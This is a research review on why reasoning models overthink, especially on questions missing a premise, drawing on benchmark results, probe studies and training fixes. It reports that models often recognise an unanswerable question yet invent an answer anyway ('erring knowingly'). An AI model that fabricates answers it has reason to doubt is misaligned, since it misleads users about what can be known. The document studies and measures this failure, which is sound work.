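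Training probably matters too, since the surplus on MATH500 ranged from 45.4% for GPT-OSS-20B to 92.0% for Qwen3-30B on the same questions. All six models date from 2025, as do GPT-5 and o3, so these results may not apply to 2026 models that set their own reasoning effort. Steps of 256 tokens are too coarse for trivial arithmetic, because the first step would include QwQ-32B-Preview's first few solutions to "2 plus 3".

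### Rechecking as insurance

Surplus tokens are easy to identify afterwards, but a model doesn't have the answer key while it is thinking. Its first answer may be wrong, and a recheck may cost little compared with a mistake. Let q be the chance that the current answer is right, f the chance that a recheck corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A recheck then changes expected accuracy by

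(1 − q) · f − q · b.

With the invented values q = 0.9, f = 0.3 and b = 0.01, accuracy rises by 0.03 − 0.009, or 2.1 percentage points. For a trivial sum, q might be 0.9999. Even if rechecking never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, it would fix only three answers in 100,000. At 60 tokens each, the rechecks would use about two million tokens for every mistake they fixed. The insurance argument is therefore much stronger for a competition problem than for 2 + 3.

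Chen and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by training QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer shorter versions of its own responses. When the preferred versions ended at the first correct solution, its average response on MATH500 shrank from 2,408 to 1,016 tokens and its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they also kept a second correct solution, responses averaged 1,331 tokens and accuracy was 92.8%. Keeping the second solution seems to recover most of the lost accuracy with about 300 more tokens, although the 1.8-point difference between the two trained models is only nine of 500 problems. On ASDIV, the model trained to keep the second solution wrote about half as much as the original, and accuracy barely changed, from 96.9% to 96.8%.

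Rechecking after a correct answer can also do harm. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a distilled R1 model's reasoning on 200 MATH500 questions. Extending the reasoning with words such as "wait" raised accuracy when the model hadn't yet reached the correct answer and lowered it afterwards. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because accuracy can't rise once the model has the right answer. The result confirms that b is above zero for these questions but doesn't show whether rechecking helps overall, which depends on how often the first answer is wrong.

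A simple stopping rule can help one model and hurt another on the same task. Zhang and colleagues used questions that require counting forwards or backwards over long stretches of days, and stopped each model once it had confirmed an answer twice in a row. This halved response length for both models. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%, and allowing a third confirmation raised it to 80.2%. Qwen3-235B, which tended to abandon correct answers while exploring alternatives, improved from 52.9% to 62.2%.

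## Long reasoning on questions with missing premises

A missing-premise question leaves out a fact needed for a unique answer, so a model can't stop when it reaches the answer, as it could with a sum such as 2 + 3. One or two sentences are often enough to point out the gap, but many reasoning models write two to four times as much as they do on the complete question. Removing a fact usually makes the prompt slightly shorter and hardly changes its vocabulary or notation, so the usual surface cues don't easily explain the increase.

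### Four kinds of missing-premise question

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define the problem formally. For a question Q and a set of premises P, they write F(P, Q) for the set of answers that follow logically from the premises. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set P′, and the result is a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1.

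The full premises lead to exactly one answer, but the reduced premises P′ don't. In ordinary logic, removing a premise never makes new conclusions follow, so F(P′, Q), the set of answers to Q that follow from P′, must be empty. Many answers may still be compatible with the remaining premises.

In one of the paper's examples, Kyle buys a book for $19.50, and the task is to find its original price without knowing the discount. The original price could have been $26 with a 25% discount or $39 with a 50% discount.

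The researchers built four datasets ("MiP" stands for missing premise).

| Dataset | Questions | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiP-Formula | 50 | A program combines operators with variables that have no value | What is the value of ln(a + b)? |
| MiP-SVAMP | 300 | A story gets the question from a different story | Paco eats some of his cookies. How many pencils does she have? |
| MiP-GSM8K | 582 | A word problem loses one numerical condition | Kyle's book, without the discount |
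| MiP-MATH | 58 | A competition problem loses one necessary premise | How many students take physics, with one fact about enrolment missing |

Some reasoning on a missing-premise question can be necessary, because some gaps take much more work to find than others. It is easy to see that a story about cookies doesn't mention pencils. The school problem is harder. In its complete version, counting the overlaps between courses shows that the physics and chemistry enrolments add up to 330. Chemistry has twice as many students as physics, so 110 take physics. Without that ratio, a solver would have to do the counting before discovering that the 330 could split in many ways.

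### Response length and abstention

Fan and colleagues tested a range of models without telling them that a question might be unsolvable. They counted a response as an abstention if the model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact. The table shows results for GSM8K. Lengths are average tokens per response, including the final answer.

| Model | Original question | Premise removed | Abstained when premise removed |
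|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 1,896 | 4,780 | 10.1% |

The two conventional models wrote slightly less when a premise was missing, while the reasoning models wrote 2.4 to 3.9 times as much. Another reasoning model, S1.1-32B, averaged 5,024 tokens without the premise. The paper gives two averages for it on the original questions, 1,679 and 1,896 tokens. The larger is identical to QwQ-32B's average and looks like a copying error.

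A model can reason at length and still abstain. In this table, o1 abstained most often, even though its responses more than doubled in length. GPT-4o's responses were short, but it failed to abstain on more than half of the questions. On the competition problems, R1's average response grew from 3,200 to 7,268 tokens when the premise was missing, and it abstained on only 3.8%. GPT-4o wrote about the same amount with and without the premise, but abstained on only 15.4%. The paper lists 58 of these problems, but its percentages fit a total of 52, so each problem is worth about two percentage points.

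The way the responses were generated may exaggerate the increase for some models. The open models were set to always choose the most likely next token, which can trap a model in a repetitive loop, and loops have more opportunity to start when a question has no answer. This setting can't explain the whole increase, because o1 and o3-mini ran with their developers' default settings and also wrote much more.

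### Formulas and mismatched stories

The formulas and the mismatched stories should both be easy to recognize as unsolvable, but most reasoning models wrote far more about the formulas. The table shows average response length, with the abstention rate in brackets.

| Model | Formulas | Mismatched stories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,757 (6.0%) | 1,996 (84.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 7,937 (0.0%) | 3,487 (56.3%) |
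| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12,911 (42.0%) | 921 (88.3%) |
| o1 | 1,123 (78.0%) | 581 (99.0%) |
| o3-mini | 1,025 (76.0%) | 1,299 (93.0%) |

The results suggest that mathematical notation may itself trigger long reasoning. Prompt length can't explain them, because a formula is shorter than a story. But o3-mini wrote more about the stories, so any such effect doesn't hold for every model.

The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to how a question looks. A symbol can have several conventional meanings, and checking them takes time. When S1.1 was asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, it tried a mathematical constant, the number of letters in "gamma", the positions of letters in the Greek alphabet, and a programming language. After more than 67 paragraphs, it treated the letters as Greek numerals and answered 3 + 60 = 63. A question that tells a story about cookies and then asks for a number of pencils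 offers far fewer ways to reach an answer.

The formulas also allow a reasonable answer, such as "ln(a + b), which can't be simplified." The grader accepted only responses that said the question lacked information, so it might have counted this one as a failure. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses a finer scheme that separates silently inventing a fact from stating an assumption, abstaining, giving a conditional answer, and asking for the missing premise. Its preferred responses are the last two. For Kyle's book, a conditional answer would be 19.50/(1 − d), where d is the discount.

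Neither set has solvable originals, so we don't know how much these models write about ordinary formulas and stories of the same kind. To isolate the effect of notation, researchers could compare "a = 3. What is a + b?" with "Ann has 3 apples and Ben has some apples. How many do they have together?" Both questions leave out the second number, and each would also need a solvable version that includes it.

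### Early doubts about the question

When a question is missing a premise, doubt about it usually appears almost immediately in a reasoning model's response. Fan and colleagues split responses into steps at blank lines and used GPT-4o to find the first step that contained doubt about whether the problem was solvable. The table shows the results for GSM8K questions with a premise removed.

| Model | Responses with doubt | Average step of first doubt | Average number of steps |
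|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3% | 3.9 | 55 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.6% | 1.8 | 98 |
| S1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 80 |

More than 90% of the steps came after the first expression of doubt. On the formulas, every response from all four models contained such an expression, on average before the second step.

These figures suggest a stopping failure, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o finds doubt in responses to solvable questions. Reasoning models often question the wording of ordinary problems, so some of these early doubts may be routine. GPT-4o's judgements were also unstable, and the researchers ran each one three times.

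In its response about Kyle's book, R1 noticed early on that the question didn't state the discount. It then considered sales tax, a typical discount of 25%, an earlier question that might have given the rate, and a trick in which the original price was $19.50. At several points it repeated that there was no way to calculate the price. It was sensible to look for another reading, since a first doubt doesn't settle whether a question can be answered, but not to keep returning to the same gap.

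R1 also used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when a premise was missing, compared with about 4 times on the original questions, though the responses were only 2.6 times as long. Its use of "check" rose only from 2.5 to 3.8 times per response. The models seem to have used most of the extra text to look for an interpretation that would make the question solvable, whereas most of the extra text on "2 plus 3" went to confirming an answer.

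Fan and colleagues also measured repetition in S1.1's responses by comparing sentence embeddings of the steps. The average cosine similarity between steps was 0.50 when a premise was missing and 0.45 on the original questions. The difference is small, and the comparison used only responses with more than 50 steps. S1.1 averaged 29 steps on the original questions, so the responses to those questions in this comparison were unusually long. The steps may also be more similar when a premise is missing because the question contains less to discuss.

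### Learning the habit from 50 responses

Fan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without adequate limits on length produces this behaviour, and that distillation passes it on to other models. To test whether a model can learn it by imitation, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model, on 50 of R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas, then tested it on GSM8K.

| Measure | Before | After |
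|---|---|---|
| Tokens, premise removed | 262 | 2,447 |
| Tokens, original questions | 272 | 1,838 |
| Abstention, premise removed | 34.0% | 5.2% |
| Accuracy, original questions | 91.9% | 90.7% |

Fifty examples were enough to change the model's behaviour on questions of a different kind. But its responses to solvable questions also grew almost sevenfold, so it mostly learned to write longer responses to everything. Its responses were still a third longer when a premise was missing, and only that difference is specific to those questions. The drop in abstention is easier to trace to the examples, because R1 itself abstained on only 6% of the formulas. Training a second copy on 50 of R1's responses to solvable questions would show whether the unsolvable examples mattered.

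*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reviews evidence that intensive fine-tuning for reasoning can weaken a model's ability to abstain from answering, possibly because rewarding extended reasoning suppresses refusals.

### Probes for answerability

A model's hidden states may encode that a question has no answer even when its final response doesn't say so. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for such a signal in five open reasoning models. They used SUM, a set of competition-style mathematics problems and versions of them altered to be unsolvable. The alterations delete key information, make it ambiguous, add unrealistic conditions, introduce unrelated objects, or remove the question itself.

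Unlike Fan and colleagues, they told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models still often failed to do so. The table shows average thinking length on 284 solvable and 284 unsolvable problems, and how often each model abstained on the unsolvable ones.

| Model | Solvable | Unsolvable | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,446 | 5,088 | 16.9% |
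| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,169 | 4,878 | 21.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,671 | 3,820 | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,245 | 4,411 | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,768 | 3,713 | 54.2% |

The distilled models thought 43% to 54% longer about the unsolvable problems than the solvable ones, while the Qwen3 models spent about the same time on both. On UMWP, a set of easier word problems, the Qwen3 models also spent about 45% longer thinking about unsolvable problems.

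The average response lengths reported for unsolvable problems may be too low. Liu and colleagues stopped every response at 10,000 tokens and report that R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed to finish on 55.3% of these problems. If all of those attempts had used the full 10,000 tokens, the average would be at least 5,530, but the reported average is 5,088. The averages may leave out some unfinished attempts.

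For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to classify a problem as solvable or unsolvable from the combined output of the layer's attention heads:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · x)).

Here x is the vector of activations at one token, θ holds the probe's weights, and p is the estimated probability that the problem is unsolvable. They used 2,000 pairs of problems for training and 200 pairs to choose the best layer. They sampled 1,000 token positions from the model's reasoning on each problem, which gives about four million training vectors per layer. To classify a new problem partway through the reasoning, they averaged p over the tokens written so far.

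The probes became steadily more accurate as reasoning progressed, and most exceeded 80% by the end. Their AUROC over the full reasoning was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM. They did about as well on UMWP without further training, at 0.87 to 0.97.

The probe's accuracy could have risen without the model becoming more certain. If the signal at each token is weak and noisy, an average over 1,000 tokens will separate the two kinds of problem better than an average over ten, even if the signal never gets stronger. Plotting the probe's accuracy on single tokens at each stage would show whether the signal itself gets stronger.

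### What the answerability probes might detect

The probes could partly be detecting surface traces of the alterations. A problem whose final question is missing looks different from a complete one, and an unrelated object may add words that don't fit the rest. Shorter prompts or vague phrases might also show that a problem was altered. The training and test problems in SUM have the same kinds of alterations, so testing on new SUM problems doesn't remove these cues.

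The transfer to UMWP rules out cues that appear only in SUM, but not cues common to both datasets, such as an abrupt ending where a question used to be. As with difficulty probes, a classifier given only the problem text would be a useful baseline, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

Another control would use edited problems that remain solvable. Researchers could delete an unnecessary sentence from one problem and a necessary sentence of the same length from another. If the probe flagged both problems, it would be detecting the edit, but if it flagged only the second, it would have to be using something closer to whether the problem can be answered.

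The signal may also come from the model's own reasoning, because the probes read activations during thinking, not before it begins. Once the model has written that the problem gives no value for some quantity, the nearby activations will reflect those words. A probe could also detect the hesitant style that models use on unsolvable problems. Either signal would carry information about answerability, but neither would reveal awareness beyond what the text already shows.

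These probes also can't show whether the missing premise affects the model's initial estimate of length, because they start with the thinking. Training an answerability probe at the token that opens the thinking would show whether the information is available that early. It might not be for the school problem, since finding the missing premise takes some algebra.

### Recognition without abstention

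Liu and colleagues call the models' behaviour "erring knowingly", because the models often seem to recognize the flaw but answer anyway or keep thinking. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, but the model abstained on only 21% of the unsolvable SUM problems. It invented answers to 25% and failed to finish on the other 54%.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and had the models answer immediately. Across the five models, more than half of the unfinished responses gave a correct "I don't know" at some point. When the models instead had to explain why the problem was unanswerable, a high share of their explanations were correct.

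These results probably overstate how much the models recognized. A long response contains many interruption points, and each is another chance to produce "I don't know". Asking a model why a problem is unanswerable also tells it that the problem is unanswerable. The models were less confident in "I don't know" during responses that ended in failure than during those that ended in abstention, so in many cases they may have only partly recognized the problem as unanswerable.

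A more practical test is to stop the reasoning early. Dynasor-CoT, an existing method, prompts the model for intermediate answers and stops its reasoning when the same answer appears three times in a row. With this rule, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 56.3%, and its thinking on unsolvable problems fell from 4,878 to 1,869 tokens. The rule gives the model no hint that a problem is unsolvable, so many of the original failures must have happened because the model kept reasoning after it could already have abstained. The rule also lowered accuracy on solvable problems from 69.7% to 62.7%.

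Liu and colleagues' own method waits until the answerability probe passes a threshold, then adds an instruction not to guess missing values and encourages the model to stop early. This raised the same model's abstention rate to 73.9% and lowered its accuracy on solvable problems only to 67.3%. Without the instruction, abstention reached 43.5%, and invented answers rose from 25.0% to 35.2%. Stopping sooner therefore isn't always enough, because the model sometimes stops with a guess instead of saying that the problem has no answer.

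### Later models and a comparison with people

The increase in length seems smaller in more recent tests. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) studied seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Nemotron 3. The questions came from GSM8K, with one variable removed to make a question unanswerable, and from AbstentionBench, which also covers false premises, outdated facts and matters of opinion.

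Responses to unanswerable questions were at least as long as those to answerable ones. The researchers estimated an 85% probability that they were longer, which is fairly weak evidence. The four models they went on to train averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a difference of about 20%. Fan and colleagues found two- to fourfold increases. The smaller gap here doesn't necessarily mean that newer models behave better, because the questions were more varied and the prompt told models that information might be missing and to stop as soon as possible if it was.

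Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning models with conventional versions from the same families to see whether the behaviour comes from reasoning training. The conventional versions showed no clear difference in length between the two kinds of question, but the uncertainty ranged from about 760 tokens shorter to 710 tokens longer, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of 200 tokens. The results for abstention were clearer, with a larger gap between answering well and abstaining well in the reasoning versions.

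The same study tested people on 24 of these questions. The 83 participants in the analysis first chose whether each question was answerable, then typed an answer or explained what was missing. They took about the same time on answerable and unanswerable questions, and any difference was probably no more than about 20% in either direction. On the mathematics questions, they may have spent slightly longer when an answer existed. These times include typing, which could hide a difference in thinking time. People were less accurate at recognizing unanswerable mathematics questions than answerable ones, so a missing premise isn't always obvious.

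In the models' reasoning, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that at most about 25% of the text was needed to identify the missing information. They then used GRPO to train three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using a reward that penalizes text after that point:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · acc − 0.5 · (n − k)/n.

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. If a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 20 and correctly abstains after 80 sentences, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it had stopped after 25 sentences, its reward would have been 0.9.

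After this training, average length fell to 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and 689 on answerable ones, whereas before it the average had been higher on unanswerable questions. Abstention improved by about 15 percentage points, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three. The 4-billion-parameter models still mentioned the missing information at about the same point as before, so the reduction came mainly from the text after that point. This is good evidence that much of that text had been unnecessary.

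A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, but thinking on unanswerable questions stayed at 1,170 tokens. A model can therefore learn to decline a question but still keep thinking after it has found the missing premise.

None of these is a leading commercial model from 2026. Comparable figures for such models don't seem to be public, so it is unclear how much the 2026 models still overthink missing-premise questions.

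### Stopping failure or misestimate

The paired GSM8K questions are some evidence against the idea that models misjudge difficulty from surface cues. The two versions share almost all of their wording, and the unsolvable one is usually shorter and has one fewer number, yet R1 wrote 2.6 times as much on it. A model that judged difficulty by length or notation should write about the same amount on both, or slightly less on the unsolvable one. A length floor can't explain the difference either, since it would apply equally to both.

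The initial estimate could still rise if the hidden states already reflect that the facts don't lead to an answer, or that the question is unlike those in training. In Palod and colleagues' experiments, some of the longest traces came on unfamiliar empty grids. No published study seems to have applied a length probe to missing-premise questions. If a probe predicted about 1,200 tokens for both versions of a GSM8K problem, that would point to a failure to stop. If it predicted 3,000 for the unsolvable version, that would point to a wrong initial estimate, unless the probe was unreliable on such questions.

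The model may also be answering a different question from the one the user asked, which is how *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) explains failures to abstain. When S1.1 treated ((γ)) + Ξ as a puzzle about Greek numerals, its long reasoning suited the puzzle but not the original question. On this account, the model misjudges what the user wanted, not how hard the question looked. This explanation fits responses that commit to one reading better than those that keep returning to the missing fact.

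Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms an unstated guess at the answer as soon as it reads a question, and reflects excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. In experiments on complex reasoning tasks, they reduced redundant reasoning by removing the question from the model's input partway through. If the same mechanism operates when a question lacks a premise, removing the question after the first clear statement that the premise is missing should shorten the rest of the thinking.

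Long thinking on unsolvable questions can also be defended as a response to difficulty, if difficulty is measured by pass rate. An unsolvable question has no correct answer, so if only a definite answer counts as success, its pass rate is zero and it is maximally hard. Counting abstentions as correct weakens this defence but doesn't remove it, because R1 abstained on only 16.5% of the unsolvable GSM8K questions, so they were still hard for it.

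But a question can have a low pass rate and still need little work. A solver can show that Kyle's question has no unique answer by finding two possible discounts that give different prices. This takes only two divisions, so the question is easy as measured by the number of operations needed. The pass rate is low because R1 doesn't settle on the right response, even though it usually identifies the missing premise within a few steps. A pass rate of zero also doesn't always lead to longer thinking. Su and colleagues found that responses to the MATH problems that neither model ever solved were shorter than responses to slightly easier ones.

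Continuing after a doubt may also have been reasonable on the questions used in training. Suppose a model doubts every unsolvable question and 20% of solvable ones. If one training question in 1,000 is unsolvable, the chance that a doubted question really is unsolvable is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.2),

or about 0.5%. A model that abstained at the first doubt would almost always lose its reward, so training would teach it to keep looking for a solution. If half of the questions were unsolvable, the chance would be about 83%, and stopping early would usually pay. About 60% of the examples in Tsvilodub and colleagues' training set were unanswerable, which may be why even the reward for accuracy alone improved abstention.
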